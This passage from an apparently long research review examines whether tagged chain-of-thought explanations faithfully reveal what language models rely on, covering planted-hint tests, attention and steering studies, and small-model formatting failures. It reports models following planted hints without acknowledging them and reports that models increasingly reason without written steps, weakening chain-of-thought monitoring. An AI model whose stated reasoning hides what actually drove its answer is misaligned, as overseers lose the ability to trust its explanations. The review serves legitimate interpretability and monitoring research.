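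But misleading reasoning would also produce an indirect effect. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for Saturn, and that case raises the probability of "Saturn", the reasoning affects the answer but the reader still doesn't know why it is one-sided. Some of the indirect effect may also come from the model copying an answer stated in its chain of thought, such as the letter B. Garcia found that small models often repeat a wrong answer line placed at the end of their reasoning.

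Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention it:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is now the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* responses. With the professor hint, the Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with *k* as a sign that many omissions result from selecting what to include in limited space.

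The rise alone is weak evidence, because this probability grows with *k* whenever any response mentions the hint. A model that did so in 13% of its responses would score about 0.89 at *k* = 16, and a user who read one response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The comparison between hints is more useful. When the hint was a tag in the question or a black square beside an option, the small models' scores barely rose, so they almost never mentioned those cues however often they answered. (Among two larger models, Qwen3-32B improved somewhat on all three hints.)

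These scores also depend on an inaccurate model that decided whether each response mentioned the hint. Its recall was 31% and its precision was 36%, so nearly two-thirds of the mentions it reported were wrong. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and forgetting experiments on responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. That check doesn't cover the repeated-response scores, where false detections add up over 16 attempts.

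Their argument succeeds against a sweeping conclusion, since an unmentioned hint doesn't make the stated reasons irrelevant. It is less helpful when an explanation omits the factor that changed the answer. A reader can't tell from the sentence about Saturn's spin that the model would have answered Jupiter without the professor's hint. In the terms used earlier for tags, the argument supports the precision of explanations, because the cited factors may all have mattered, but planted hints reveal low recall.

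### Shortening or altering the steps

Another group of tests changes the reasoning but not the question. In separate tests in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with filler. The three-dots experiment is a version of the filler test.

The recycling problem from the HoT prompt illustrates the first two tests. If an experimenter changes "144 / 12 = 12 sets" to "13 sets" and the model continues from there, the total should become $12.50. If the model still answers $12, it either ignored the line or noticed the mistake. If the experimenter instead stops the model after its first line and asks for an answer, a reply of $12 shows that it didn't need to write the rest. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task, as Somov and colleagues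 later found for checklists and program traces.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual reasoning steps without editing them. They stopped a model before and after each step, let it continue 50 times from each point, and measured the share of runs that ended with its original answer. A step's "advantage" is the change in that share. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for an error, in two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first check, on the problem's set-up, changed nothing. The second, on the coordinates of a point, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

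Only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then had other language models pick out those steps from the text alone. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Guessing would score about 0.02. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong answer, where the practical limit was about 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a right answer, where the limit was 0.51 to 0.64.

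The judges were models, and people might do better or worse. The reasoning came from small models working on mathematics. A useful step can also have an advantage of zero. A capable model will divide 144 by 12 in almost every attempt at the recycling problem, so writing the division down hardly changes the odds of a correct answer, even though the total depends on it. Tags on "144 cans" and "12 cans" could therefore be accurate at a step with no advantage.

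Du and colleagues also combined their method with a planted hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue that the writer was not. The share of answers that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the other responses with the cue, the answer was nearly certain from the start, and even the steps that mentioned the cue did not change it. A response can therefore acknowledge a hint even when its written reasoning has little effect on the answer.

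### Answers reached without written reasoning

Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In AISI's tests, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

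Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks, with 14 models and 43 benchmarks. According to a summary by MATS, a research fellowship programme, the length of task that the best models can do without written reasoning, with a 50% success rate, has doubled roughly every year for six years. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link the ability to do tasks without written reasoning to how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and to some changes in its architecture.

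Most school word problems take a good student a few minutes at most, so a current model could probably solve many of them without using its tagged copy of the question. The model may still use the written steps when they are there, but because it can more easily answer without them, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the tags played any part.

### Would a model tag a hint it had followed?

Because the HoT prompt asks for relevant phrases, a model has a reason to leave the professor's guess untagged even if the guess determined the answer, as with the stray "$12" on Lena's worksheet. This is an inference from the prompt's wording and from models' behaviour in ordinary chains of thought, not a measured result. It could be wrong for some hints. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model might tag it as a fact and cite it in the answer, which would be more faithful than most of the responses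 described above.

A planted-hint test of HoT would need its own scoring rule, because the model repeats the hint when it copies the question. The experimenter should count the hint as acknowledged only when the model tags it and reuses the tag in its answer. Someone would also have to read the step around the tag, because a model could cite the professor's opinion to reject it and then choose B for another stated reason.

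The experimenter should test the same hinted questions with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, with HoT, and with a version of HoT that asks for tags on anything that influenced the answer. Questions without hints would show how often each prompt leads to false reports. The experimenter should also record how often models follow the hint under each prompt, because copying the question repeats the professor's opinion, and Mehta's results suggest that drawing attention to a hint can make a model more likely to follow it.

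## Measurements of attention inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues think that tagging a fact makes a model attend to it. They looked for signs of this by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text. They took the measurements in Llama and Qwen models, whose internal workings are open to researchers.

As a model processes a token, it scores that token and every earlier one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It combines information from all those tokens in proportion to their weights. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that a token's "key" affects how much attention it receives, and its "value" affects what information it contributes. When a model is about to write the number of sets in the recycling answer, it might give "144" a weight of 0.5 and "12" a weight of 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other tokens.

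Each layer of a model has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) lists 16 layers of 32 heads for Llama-3.2-1B, so even this small model has 512 sets of weights for each token. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, which lets information move between positions. By the last layer, the model's internal record for the word "cans" may include the number 144, so a large weight on "cans" may partly reflect the number.

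### Attention to the tags and the tagged words

Nguyen and colleagues measured attention in the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, averaged over all heads. For ordinary chain of thought, they used the key phrases that would have had tags in a HoT response. They report these percentages of total attention:

| Tokens | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrases, ordinary chain of thought | 3.34 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
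| Key phrases, HoT | 2.79 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Tags, HoT | 5.61 | 3.45 | 4.53 |

The key phrases received about 17% less attention when tagged than when untagged, and the tags received nearly twice as much attention as the phrases. If tagging worked simply by directing attention to the tagged words, attention to the phrases should have increased.

Nguyen and colleagues call the drop surprising. They suggest that the tags take attention away from non-essential tokens, so the facts gain relative to the rest of the text. That is possible, but they give no figure for the non-essential tokens. They also compare HoT's combined attention to tags and phrases, 6.85%, with 2.80% for ordinary chain of thought, which has no tags.

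It is also unclear what the numbers measure. The formula for a group of tokens *S* is

(1 / |*S*|) Σ_{i in S} Σ_j *A*_{j,i}

where *A*_{j,i} is the weight on token *i* when the model processes token *j*, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in the group. This is the average attention received per token, not a percentage of the total. Since each token gives out weights that add up to 1, the average over the whole text must be exactly 1, and a result of 2.80 would mean 2.8 times the average.

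If the figures are percentages of total attention, they depend on the number of tokens in each group. An opening and a closing tag probably take several tokens each, so they could receive more attention than a short phrase such as "$0.50" just because they contain more tokens. HoT responses are also longer, which leaves a smaller share for any one phrase. If the figures are averages per token, they depend on position, because a token near the start can receive attention from more later tokens than one near the end. A fair comparison would match the groups on token count and position.

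### Whether tags store the phrases they enclose

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that tags receive high attention because the model's internal record for a tag contains the information in the phrase it encloses. Attention to the tag would then be an indirect way of using the phrase. They compare this to image models, in which some background patches receive a lot of attention and hold information about the whole image.

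Dangal and Shakya's other comparison, with "attention sinks", is less helpful to the hypothesis. They describe a sink as a disproportionate amount of attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. A token can evidently receive a lot of attention without being relevant, and this might also be true of tags.

The attention figures can't show what information the tags held, because they measure only how much weight the tags received. Separate figures for opening and closing tags would help a little, because the closing tag is more likely to hold information about the phrase. The closing tag comes after the copied phrase. When the model writes the opening tag, it hasn't copied the phrase yet, though it can attend to the phrase in the original question.

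A direct test would replace the model's internal activity at a tag, a technique known as activation patching. The recycling problem could work like this:

1. Run the model on the problem with 144 cans, where the total is $12.
2. Run it on a version with 156 cans, where the total is $12.50, and save the activity at the closing tag after "156 cans".
3. Repeat the first run, but insert the saved activity at the closing tag after "144 cans" and leave all the words alone.

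If the answer moves towards $12.50, the tag holds the number and the model uses it. If the answer stays at $12, the tag may still hold the number, since the model can also get 144 from the words in the question and the copy. The experimenter should also try the swap in an untagged copy, at the comma or full stop after the phrase, because any token that follows a number might store it. In that case, tags would have no special role.

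A classifier might recover "144" from the activity at the tag even if the model never retrieves it from there, so recovering it would not show that the model uses the tag. *COMPASS* (2026), which looks for the attention heads behind correct reasoning, found that only a small number of heads altered the model's answer when their activity was changed, although many more encoded whether the answer was correct.

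### Attention entropy in fine-tuned models

Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 3,187 HoT responses written by Gemini-1.5-Pro. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 3,187 ordinary chain-of-thought responses. They then measured attention entropy on altered puzzles, such as the one about infertile lions.

Attention entropy measures how widely a model spreads its attention. If *pᵢ* is the weight on token *i*, the entropy is

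H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here are three ways to divide attention among four tokens, with the entropy in natural logarithms:

| Token | Even | Mostly on "infertile" | Mostly on "field" |
|---|---|---|---|
| permanently | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| infertile | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| lions | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| field | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Entropy** | **1.39** | **0.94** | **0.94** |

The last two columns have the same entropy, although only one gives more weight to the word that solves the puzzle. Entropy falls when attention becomes more concentrated, regardless of which words receive it.

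HoT training lowered the entropy of both models:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary training | After HoT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.671 | 1.847 | 1.524 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.150 | 2.141 | 1.773 |

If the logarithms are natural, Qwen's drop from 2.150 to 1.773 is like going from even attention over 8.6 tokens to even attention over 5.9.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the HoT-trained models "pay more attention to tagged facts". The entropy figures don't support this, because attention could have become more concentrated on the facts, the tags or the first token of the text. The models answered more of the puzzles correctly after HoT training, so some of the extra concentration may well have been on useful words, but accuracy can improve for other reasons.

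Copying could also explain the lower entropy. When a model copies a sentence, its attention is likely to concentrate on the next word of the original. If the measurements include the model's response, a HoT-trained model might have lower entropy simply because much of its response is copied. Training a third version on responses that copy the question without tags would show how much the tags contribute.

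A single entropy figure can also hide large differences between layers. On ordinary encyclopedia text, Dangal and Shakya measured an entropy of 0.91 in layer 3 of Llama-3.2-1B and 2.25 in layer 8. That difference is about nine times the drop that HoT training produced in the same model.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even if the model did attend to the tagged words, that might not show that it relied on them. Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) on recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads text word by word. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: how much the prediction changed when they removed the word, and how sensitive the prediction was to a tiny change in the word.

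On film reviews, the rank correlation with removal averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation with sensitivity was 0.37, but it rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately before applying attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlations are weak because recurrent networks mix information between words. The network's representation of each word can contain information from every other word, so a weight on "waste" isn't necessarily a weight on the meaning of "waste". Large language models also mix information between positions, and the hypothesis about tags depends on this mixing.

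Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review that included the words "what a waste of time", the model's attention fell heavily on "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", the predicted probability that the review was negative stayed the same. But changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a few words in a patient's notes strongly indicated diabetes.

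Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than those the model had learned, so the existence of substitutes doesn't prove that the learned weights explain nothing. Jain and Wallace had themselves conceded that a model might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights and that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation.

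Attention weights also don't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. A model could attend closely to the guess by Omar's friend in order to reject it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats showing the direction of a word's effect as a requirement for faithfulness.

Training can make attention look more sensible without making it faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged a model's attention sensible 93.3% of the time with direct training of the attention and 87.9% without it. But using the trained weights to search for the most influential word took longer than searching at random. HoT training could have a similar effect, since it teaches a model to mark the phrases that people consider important.

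Attention becomes more useful when researchers calibrate it against removal tests. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that a plain average over all heads, which the HoT measurements also use, can be a poor guide to influence. In one example, a model correctly answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head put high weights on the three distances in the passage (27, 21 and 25), while two others put high weights on seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

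Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score for a piece of text *s* is

score(*s*) = Σ θ_{ℓh} *a*_{ℓh}(*s*)

where *a*_{ℓh}(*s*) is the attention that *s* receives from head *h* in layer ℓ, and θ_{ℓh} is the trust placed in that head. To learn the θ values, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of the text 32 times for each, and fitted the scores to the effects. AT2 then predicted the effects of removals in new examples about as well as methods that carry out many removals each time. It also worked on a small reasoning model, where it traced sentences of the final response to earlier thoughts.

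### Steering attention towards chosen phrases

Researchers can also change a model's attention and see how its answer changes. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which increases attention to phrases that a user highlights. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the model choose the text to emphasize, which makes their experiment the closest to HoT. The model first copies out the sentence that best supports an answer, and software finds that sentence in the passage. The model then answers from the original prompt while the software reduces attention to everything else in selected heads.

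The reduction divides the weights of all other tokens by 100 before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A sentence that had 10% of a head's attention would end up with 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/100), or about 92%.

Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions with Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA:

| Condition | Answers that exactly match (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 42.6 |
| Chosen sentences repeated in the prompt | 42.1 |
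| Attention steered to the whole passage | 54.9 |
| Attention steered to the chosen sentences | 58.1 |

Steering can clearly affect answers, but most of the gain didn't depend on the model's choice of sentences. Steering to the whole passage added 12.3 points, and narrowing it to the chosen sentences added another 3.2. Repeating the chosen sentences as text, which is more like what HoT does, made almost no difference. (The models in this experiment answered without written reasoning, so repetition might do more in a HoT response.)

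Other steering results vary. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) reports that steering made seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters follow instructions better. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), steering towards the user's whole prompt raised one Llama 2 model's score on a reading task from 18.6 to 19.0 and left another's unchanged at 22.2.

Dangal and Shakya increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. This didn't help GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, seemed to harm Llama-3.2-3B in two runs, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that such tokens matter because of the information they hold, not the attention they receive. This fits the idea that tags store phrases, but it goes beyond the experiment, which didn't alter the stored information. They also confirmed the increase in attention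 only between tokens five positions apart.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues steered attention towards relevant sentences, in heads they had selected because steering them worked. Dangal and Shakya made a smaller change in every head and favoured words with little content. HoT's tags have little content but are next to relevant phrases, so neither result shows what extra attention to a tag would do.

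### Using attention to check a model's tags

The HoT measurements may help explain how tagging improves accuracy, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness. They are averages over many responses, and they don't compare tagged phrases with untagged ones in the same response. A model that took the cost of Lena's pens from the stray "$12" could still show high attention to its tags and low entropy.

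AT2 could provide the missing comparison. An experimenter could calibrate it on HoT responses, then score each phrase of the question by its influence on the final answer, adding the phrase's scores from the original and the copy. If the tags are faithful, the tagged phrases should score higher than the untagged ones, including on questions with a planted hint. Scoring the original, the copy and the tags separately would show which of them the model was using.

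Steering could then confirm the result. The experimenter would reduce attention to one tagged phrase and its tags, wherever the phrase appears, and check whether the answer changes more than when attention to an untagged phrase of similar length is reduced. Reducing attention only to the phrase's copy in the restatement would test whether the answer depends on the restatement when the original question is still available.

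## Why smaller models fail to follow tagging instructions

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the two small models in their entropy measurements because the HoT prompt did not work on models of that size. Large models usually produced the format after seeing eight examples. Smaller ones left tags out, never stopped tagging or tagged the wrong things, and misplaced tags can't show what a model relied on.

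The prompt asks for several things in one response. In the recycling problem, a model must:

- copy the question without changing its words or numbers
- choose the phrases that matter, such as "144 cans"
- give each phrase its own number and close every tag
- use the same number when a phrase returns in the answer, and leave computed results untagged
- work out how much money the family gets
- stop after giving the answer

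Across six tasks, the large models tagged an average of about 10 phrases in the question and 12 in the answer. Small error rates add up over that many tags. If a model got each of the 22 tags right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 80% of its responses would have no tagging errors. At 95% accuracy per tag, about 32% of its responses would have none.

### Failures in three models

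Llama-3.1-8B often tagged results that it had calculated. In the recycling problem, a reader could follow such a tag from the 12 sets of cans back to "every 12 cans", where 12 is the number of cans, not sets. The tag creates a false link, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the number, since models usually calculate a result in order to use it. In a separate demonstration, Nguyen and colleagues show Gemini models highlighting computed results in a style of their own, and present this as a useful ability.

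The same model also repeated the prompt's examples in 5.9% of cases on AQUA and 16.41% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. When asked whether jujutsu requires all limbs, it wrote a series of other questions and answers, including one about Ariana Grande. The last question was whether a person worth £900,000 would be an American billionaire, and the model answered "true". The correct answer to the jujutsu question was "false".

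The model was probably imitating the examples too literally by writing more of them. But ordinary chain-of-thought prompts also contain eight examples, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the model repeated those. The tags may therefore have little to do with the failure.

Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B is four times as large, and Nguyen and colleagues thought its training on code might help it with HoT's logical structure, but it often left the tags out of its answers. Size therefore can't be the only factor. Without tags in the answer, a reader can see which phrases the model picked out in the question, but not where it used them.

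The most extreme failure came from Llama-3.2-1B, which had the instruction but no examples. On altered puzzles, 90% of its outputs turned into endless lists of tags. In one pattern, it alternated between well-formed tags for "constant" and "change in speed", giving each phrase a new number every time. Because a model continues its own text, each new pair of tags gives it another example of the pattern to imitate.

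### The effect on accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues compared HoT with ordinary chain of thought on 13 tasks for the first two of these models. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −2.65 | +0.23 |
| MultiArith | +1.68 | +0.16 |
| ASDiv | −1.15 | +0.10 |
| SVAMP | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| AQUA | +13.78 | −0.78 |
| R-GSM | −4.77 | +0.46 |
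| StrategyQA | −4.50 | −5.72 |
| Date | −10.02 | +0.84 |
| Five Objects | +0.40 | +4.00 |
| Seven Objects | +6.80 | +2.40 |
| Coloured Objects | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Causal judgement | +0.53 | −0.53 |
| Navigate | −2.80 | −1.60 |
| **Average** | **−0.22** | **−0.12** |

(Nguyen and colleagues print the coding model's change on Coloured Objects as a gain, but its score fell from 97.6% to 97.2%.)

On the same tasks, HoT raised the average for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models by 2.10 and 1.59 points. The 8B model's average fell by 0.22 points. Without AQUA, the one task that pulled the average up, it fell by 1.38 points.

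The AQUA result is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues say the 8B model did slightly worse on AQUA with HoT, but the loss they quote is the 70B model's. The 8B model gained, and part of its gain may come from giving a usable answer more often. Gemini-1.5-Flash gave no answer to 7.7% of AQUA questions with ordinary chain of thought, and always gave one with HoT. If the 8B model also left questions unanswered, HoT may have improved how it ended its responses more than how it solved the problems.

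Repeated examples could explain much of the loss on StrategyQA. If responses that drift into other questions are right half the time by luck, and the model would otherwise have scored its usual 66.5% on them, then drifting in 16.41% of responses would account for about 2.7 of the 4.5 points it lost.

### Weak formatting or weak reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. They say HoT gave Llama-3.1-8B no significant advantage, probably because of its "limited reasoning capabilities". For Llama-3.2-1B and similar models, they conclude the cause is "unreliable structured decoding, not insufficient reasoning ability". Both explanations could be right, since they concern different models and prompts. But a model stuck in an endless list doesn't start reasoning about the puzzle, so its output isn't evidence that it could have reasoned well enough.

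For support, they cite *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which reports instruction-following error rates of 0.69 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.22 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.17 for Qwen2.5-72B.

Murthy and colleagues found these errors in tasks without tags. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions and change the answer in a simple way, such as printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards or adding a string to the end. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to print the correct name followed by "Date". It chose the right name but wrote "Samantha" instead of "SamanthaDate".

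Other errors combine a wrong answer with a failure to follow instructions. Asked to choose between "headphone" and "clock" and print its choice in capitals, Gemma-2-9B wrote "clock" instead of "HEADPHONE". Murthy and colleagues allow a response like this to count as both a knowledge error and an instruction-following error, so a high rate of instruction-following errors doesn't rule out weak reasoning.

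Their full results give some support to the formatting explanation. Some instructions had no effect on the answer, such as adding one to an answer that wasn't a number, so the model only had to print the text of the correct option. Llama-3.2-1B did this 9% of the time and Qwen2.5-1.5B 15%, compared with 61% and 62% for the two large models. Three of the five question sets had only two options per question, so a model that guessed and printed its guess properly should have beaten 15%. Poor knowledge or reasoning therefore can't fully explain the small models' scores.

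Models may also understand an instruction but carry it out inexactly. Llama-3.1-8B did much better on some instructions when Murthy and colleagues allowed up to two wrong characters. The mistakes they describe include adding 0.1 to a number instead of 1, and inserting or dropping characters when copying an option. HoT requires a model to copy a whole question, so such mistakes could matter more there.

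The benchmark also suggests that a model with 32 billion parameters can follow instructions fairly well. The general version of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.49, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B at 0.44. Murthy and colleagues didn't test the coding version, which left out HoT tags, but its specialised training seems a more likely cause of the omission than its size.

### Whether format rules make reasoning worse

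The two explanations may be hard to separate if following a format makes a model reason less well. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested this on models from 2023 and 2024. They had the models answer questions in plain text and in several data formats, including XML, which uses paired opening and closing tags like HoT's. In one version, the prompt only asked for XML. In the other, it also specified which fields to use, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over differently worded prompts, and the percentage of XML responses that software couldn't read:

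| Model | Plain text | XML | XML with set fields | Unreadable XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 89.33 | 89.26 | 88.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.51 | 86.96 | 79.76 | 1.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.99 | 60.45 | 45.06 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.13 | 65.07 | 56.74 | 7.62 |

When responses had to use set fields, Llama-3-8B lost 18 points and Gemini-1.5-Flash lost about 1. Unreadable responses don't explain the difference, because Tam and colleagues used another language model to extract the final answer from each response, even when the formatting was broken. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 31 points although nearly all its XML was valid, so a model can get the tags right and still do worse on the problem.

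The cause might be answering before reasoning rather than the work of writing tags. On one of the other tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer first when a setting forced its output into JSON, another data format, so it had no written reasoning to draw on. Tam and colleagues don't report whether this happened with XML. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for XML with set fields also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points across prompts.

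HoT is probably less demanding than these formats because it puts tags inside ordinary sentences, asks for the answer last and provides eight examples. Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model than the one Tam and colleagues tested, lost only 2.65 points on GSM8K with HoT. Strict formats can also help. On a medical diagnosis task with 49 possible answers, Gemini-1.5-Flash did much better when the software forced it to use JSON.

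### Enforcing or repairing the format

Software can handle some of the formatting through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format and lets the model choose from the rest. Tam and colleagues tested a strict version with GPT-4o mini, in which every response had to match a set layout. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.7% under this constraint, 94.6% in plain text, and 87.2% when the prompt only asked for the format. On a task that involves joining the last letters of words, it scored 86.1% under the constraint and 83.1% in plain text.

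A similar program for HoT could force an exact copy of the question and let the model decide only where to insert tags. It could also require the model to close each tag, limit how many it inserts, and reject any number in the answer that wasn't in the copy. This would prevent the endless lists and the copying errors.

Having software handle the format would also test the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues give for the smallest models, which they did not test. If Llama-3.2-1B then solved many more puzzles, formatting was the main obstacle. If it wrote perfect tags and still got most puzzles wrong, its reasoning was also too weak. The experiment should include an ordinary prompt and one that asks the model to copy the question without tags, to check whether it gets stuck in loops without tags too.

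Another option is to repair the output afterwards. In *LPML*, Yamauchi, Sannai and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 solve mathematics problems using separate tags for its thoughts, code and answer. Software ran the code and returned the result in another tag. It also deleted any text outside the tags and any tags the model wasn't allowed to use. The deletion was necessary because the model sometimes made up the result of code that hadn't run yet.

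On 120 competition problems, the method got 60.0% right, compared with 31.7% for ordinary chain of thought and 47.5% for a method that used only code. The gain over chain of thought comes partly from running code, so it doesn't show how much the tags helped.

An example from Yamauchi and colleagues shows why correct formatting isn't enough for faithfulness. They told the model to trust the code's result over its own reasoning. The model wrote correct code but then gave a different answer from the code's result. All the information was under the proper tags, but the answer didn't depend on it. Repairing a HoT response could similarly make it look orderly without making the model use the tagged facts.

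Tam and colleagues avoided most of the loss in accuracy by having the model answer in plain text first, then convert the answer to the required format. Most models scored almost the same this way as they did with plain text. A small model could use the same approach with HoT, and perhaps leave the tagging to a larger model. But every tag would then be a citation added after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced the answer.

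### Fine-tuning on tagged answers

Yamauchi and colleagues noted that existing models don't naturally write in markup, and suggested research on fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the two small models on either Gemini-1.5-Pro's HoT responses or its ordinary ones. The responses covered 17 tasks, and they tested the models on five others. After HoT training, the models wrote tagged answers without examples in the prompt.

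Accuracy (%) on the five test tasks was:

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B: original | After ordinary training | After HoT training | Llama-3.2-1B: original | After ordinary training | After HoT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered puzzles | 13.75 | 28.75 | 38.75 | 11.20 | 13.75 | 18.75 |
| Altered AIME problems | 14.70 | 11.76 | 29.40 | 2.90 | 5.90 | 11.80 |
| Altered MATH500 problems | 20.00 | 18.00 | 28.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
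| Causal judgement (hard) | 39.50 | 15.00 | 40.00 | 21.00 | 29.50 | 32.00 |
| Time arithmetic (hard) | 18.50 | 10.00 | 28.50 | 30.50 | 45.00 | 52.50 |
| **Average as printed** | **21.30** | **16.70** | **32.94** | **15.12** | **19.24** | **27.02** |

The last average seems to be wrong, because the five scores above it average 25.01. HoT training therefore raised Llama's average by about 9.9 points, not 11.9, and Qwen's by 11.6.

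The HoT-trained models scored at least as high as both alternatives on every task, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But some of the differences come from very few questions. The scores on the altered problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, are consistent with a set of 34 problems. If that is the number, Llama's rise from 2.9% to 11.8% means it solved four problems instead of one.

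The comparison with ordinary training is less informative for Qwen, because ordinary training lowered its average. Its score on hard causal judgement fell from 39.5% to 15.0%. The easier version of that task offers only "yes" and "no". If the hard version does too, 15% is far below chance, and the model was probably failing to give usable answers. HoT training avoided this drop but raised the original model's score by only half a point.

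The gains can't be credited to the tags alone. The HoT responses contained a copy of the question and the ordinary ones didn't, so the models may have improved because they learned to restate the question. Gemini-1.5-Pro was also slightly more accurate with HoT on the 17 training tasks (89.3% against 87.6%). Unless Nguyen and colleagues removed the wrong answers, which they don't mention doing, the HoT-trained models had somewhat better answers to learn from. Training another version on untagged copies of the question, with equally accurate answers, would isolate the effect of the tags here too.

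The results also suggest that small models struggle with more than formatting. After HoT training, Llama still solved under 20% of the altered puzzles and Qwen under 40%, while the Gemini models solved more than 70% with the HoT prompt. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the trained models' tags were correct, so formatting errors may still account for some of the gap, but weak reasoning probably accounts for much of it.

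Training changed how Qwen answered the puzzle about the infertile lions. After ordinary training, it doubled the number every month and answered 8,192. After HoT training, it stated that infertile lions can't reproduce and answered 1. The second answer very likely depended on the word "infertile", since it's hard to see how a model that ignored the word would arrive at one pair.

Still, the training doesn't teach a model to report what it relied on. The model imitates Gemini's tags, and Gemini learned where to put them from its own examples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may use different information to solve the same problem, or guess, and still tag the phrases Gemini would have tagged. Doi and colleagues, by contrast, first measured which words influenced the model they were training.

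An experimenter could look for imitation in questions that Gemini gets right and the small model gets wrong. The replacement test could identify facts the small model overlooked, which a faithful response should leave untagged in the answer. If the small model tags those facts as often as Gemini does, it has learned where tags usually go without learning to show which facts it used.

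## Studies of people checking tagged answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested how coloured phrases in a tagged answer affect whether readers believe the answer. Their results concern how useful the highlights are to readers, which doesn't establish whether the highlights are faithful. Tags that had no effect on the model's answer could still help a reader spot a mistake.

### The HoT reader study

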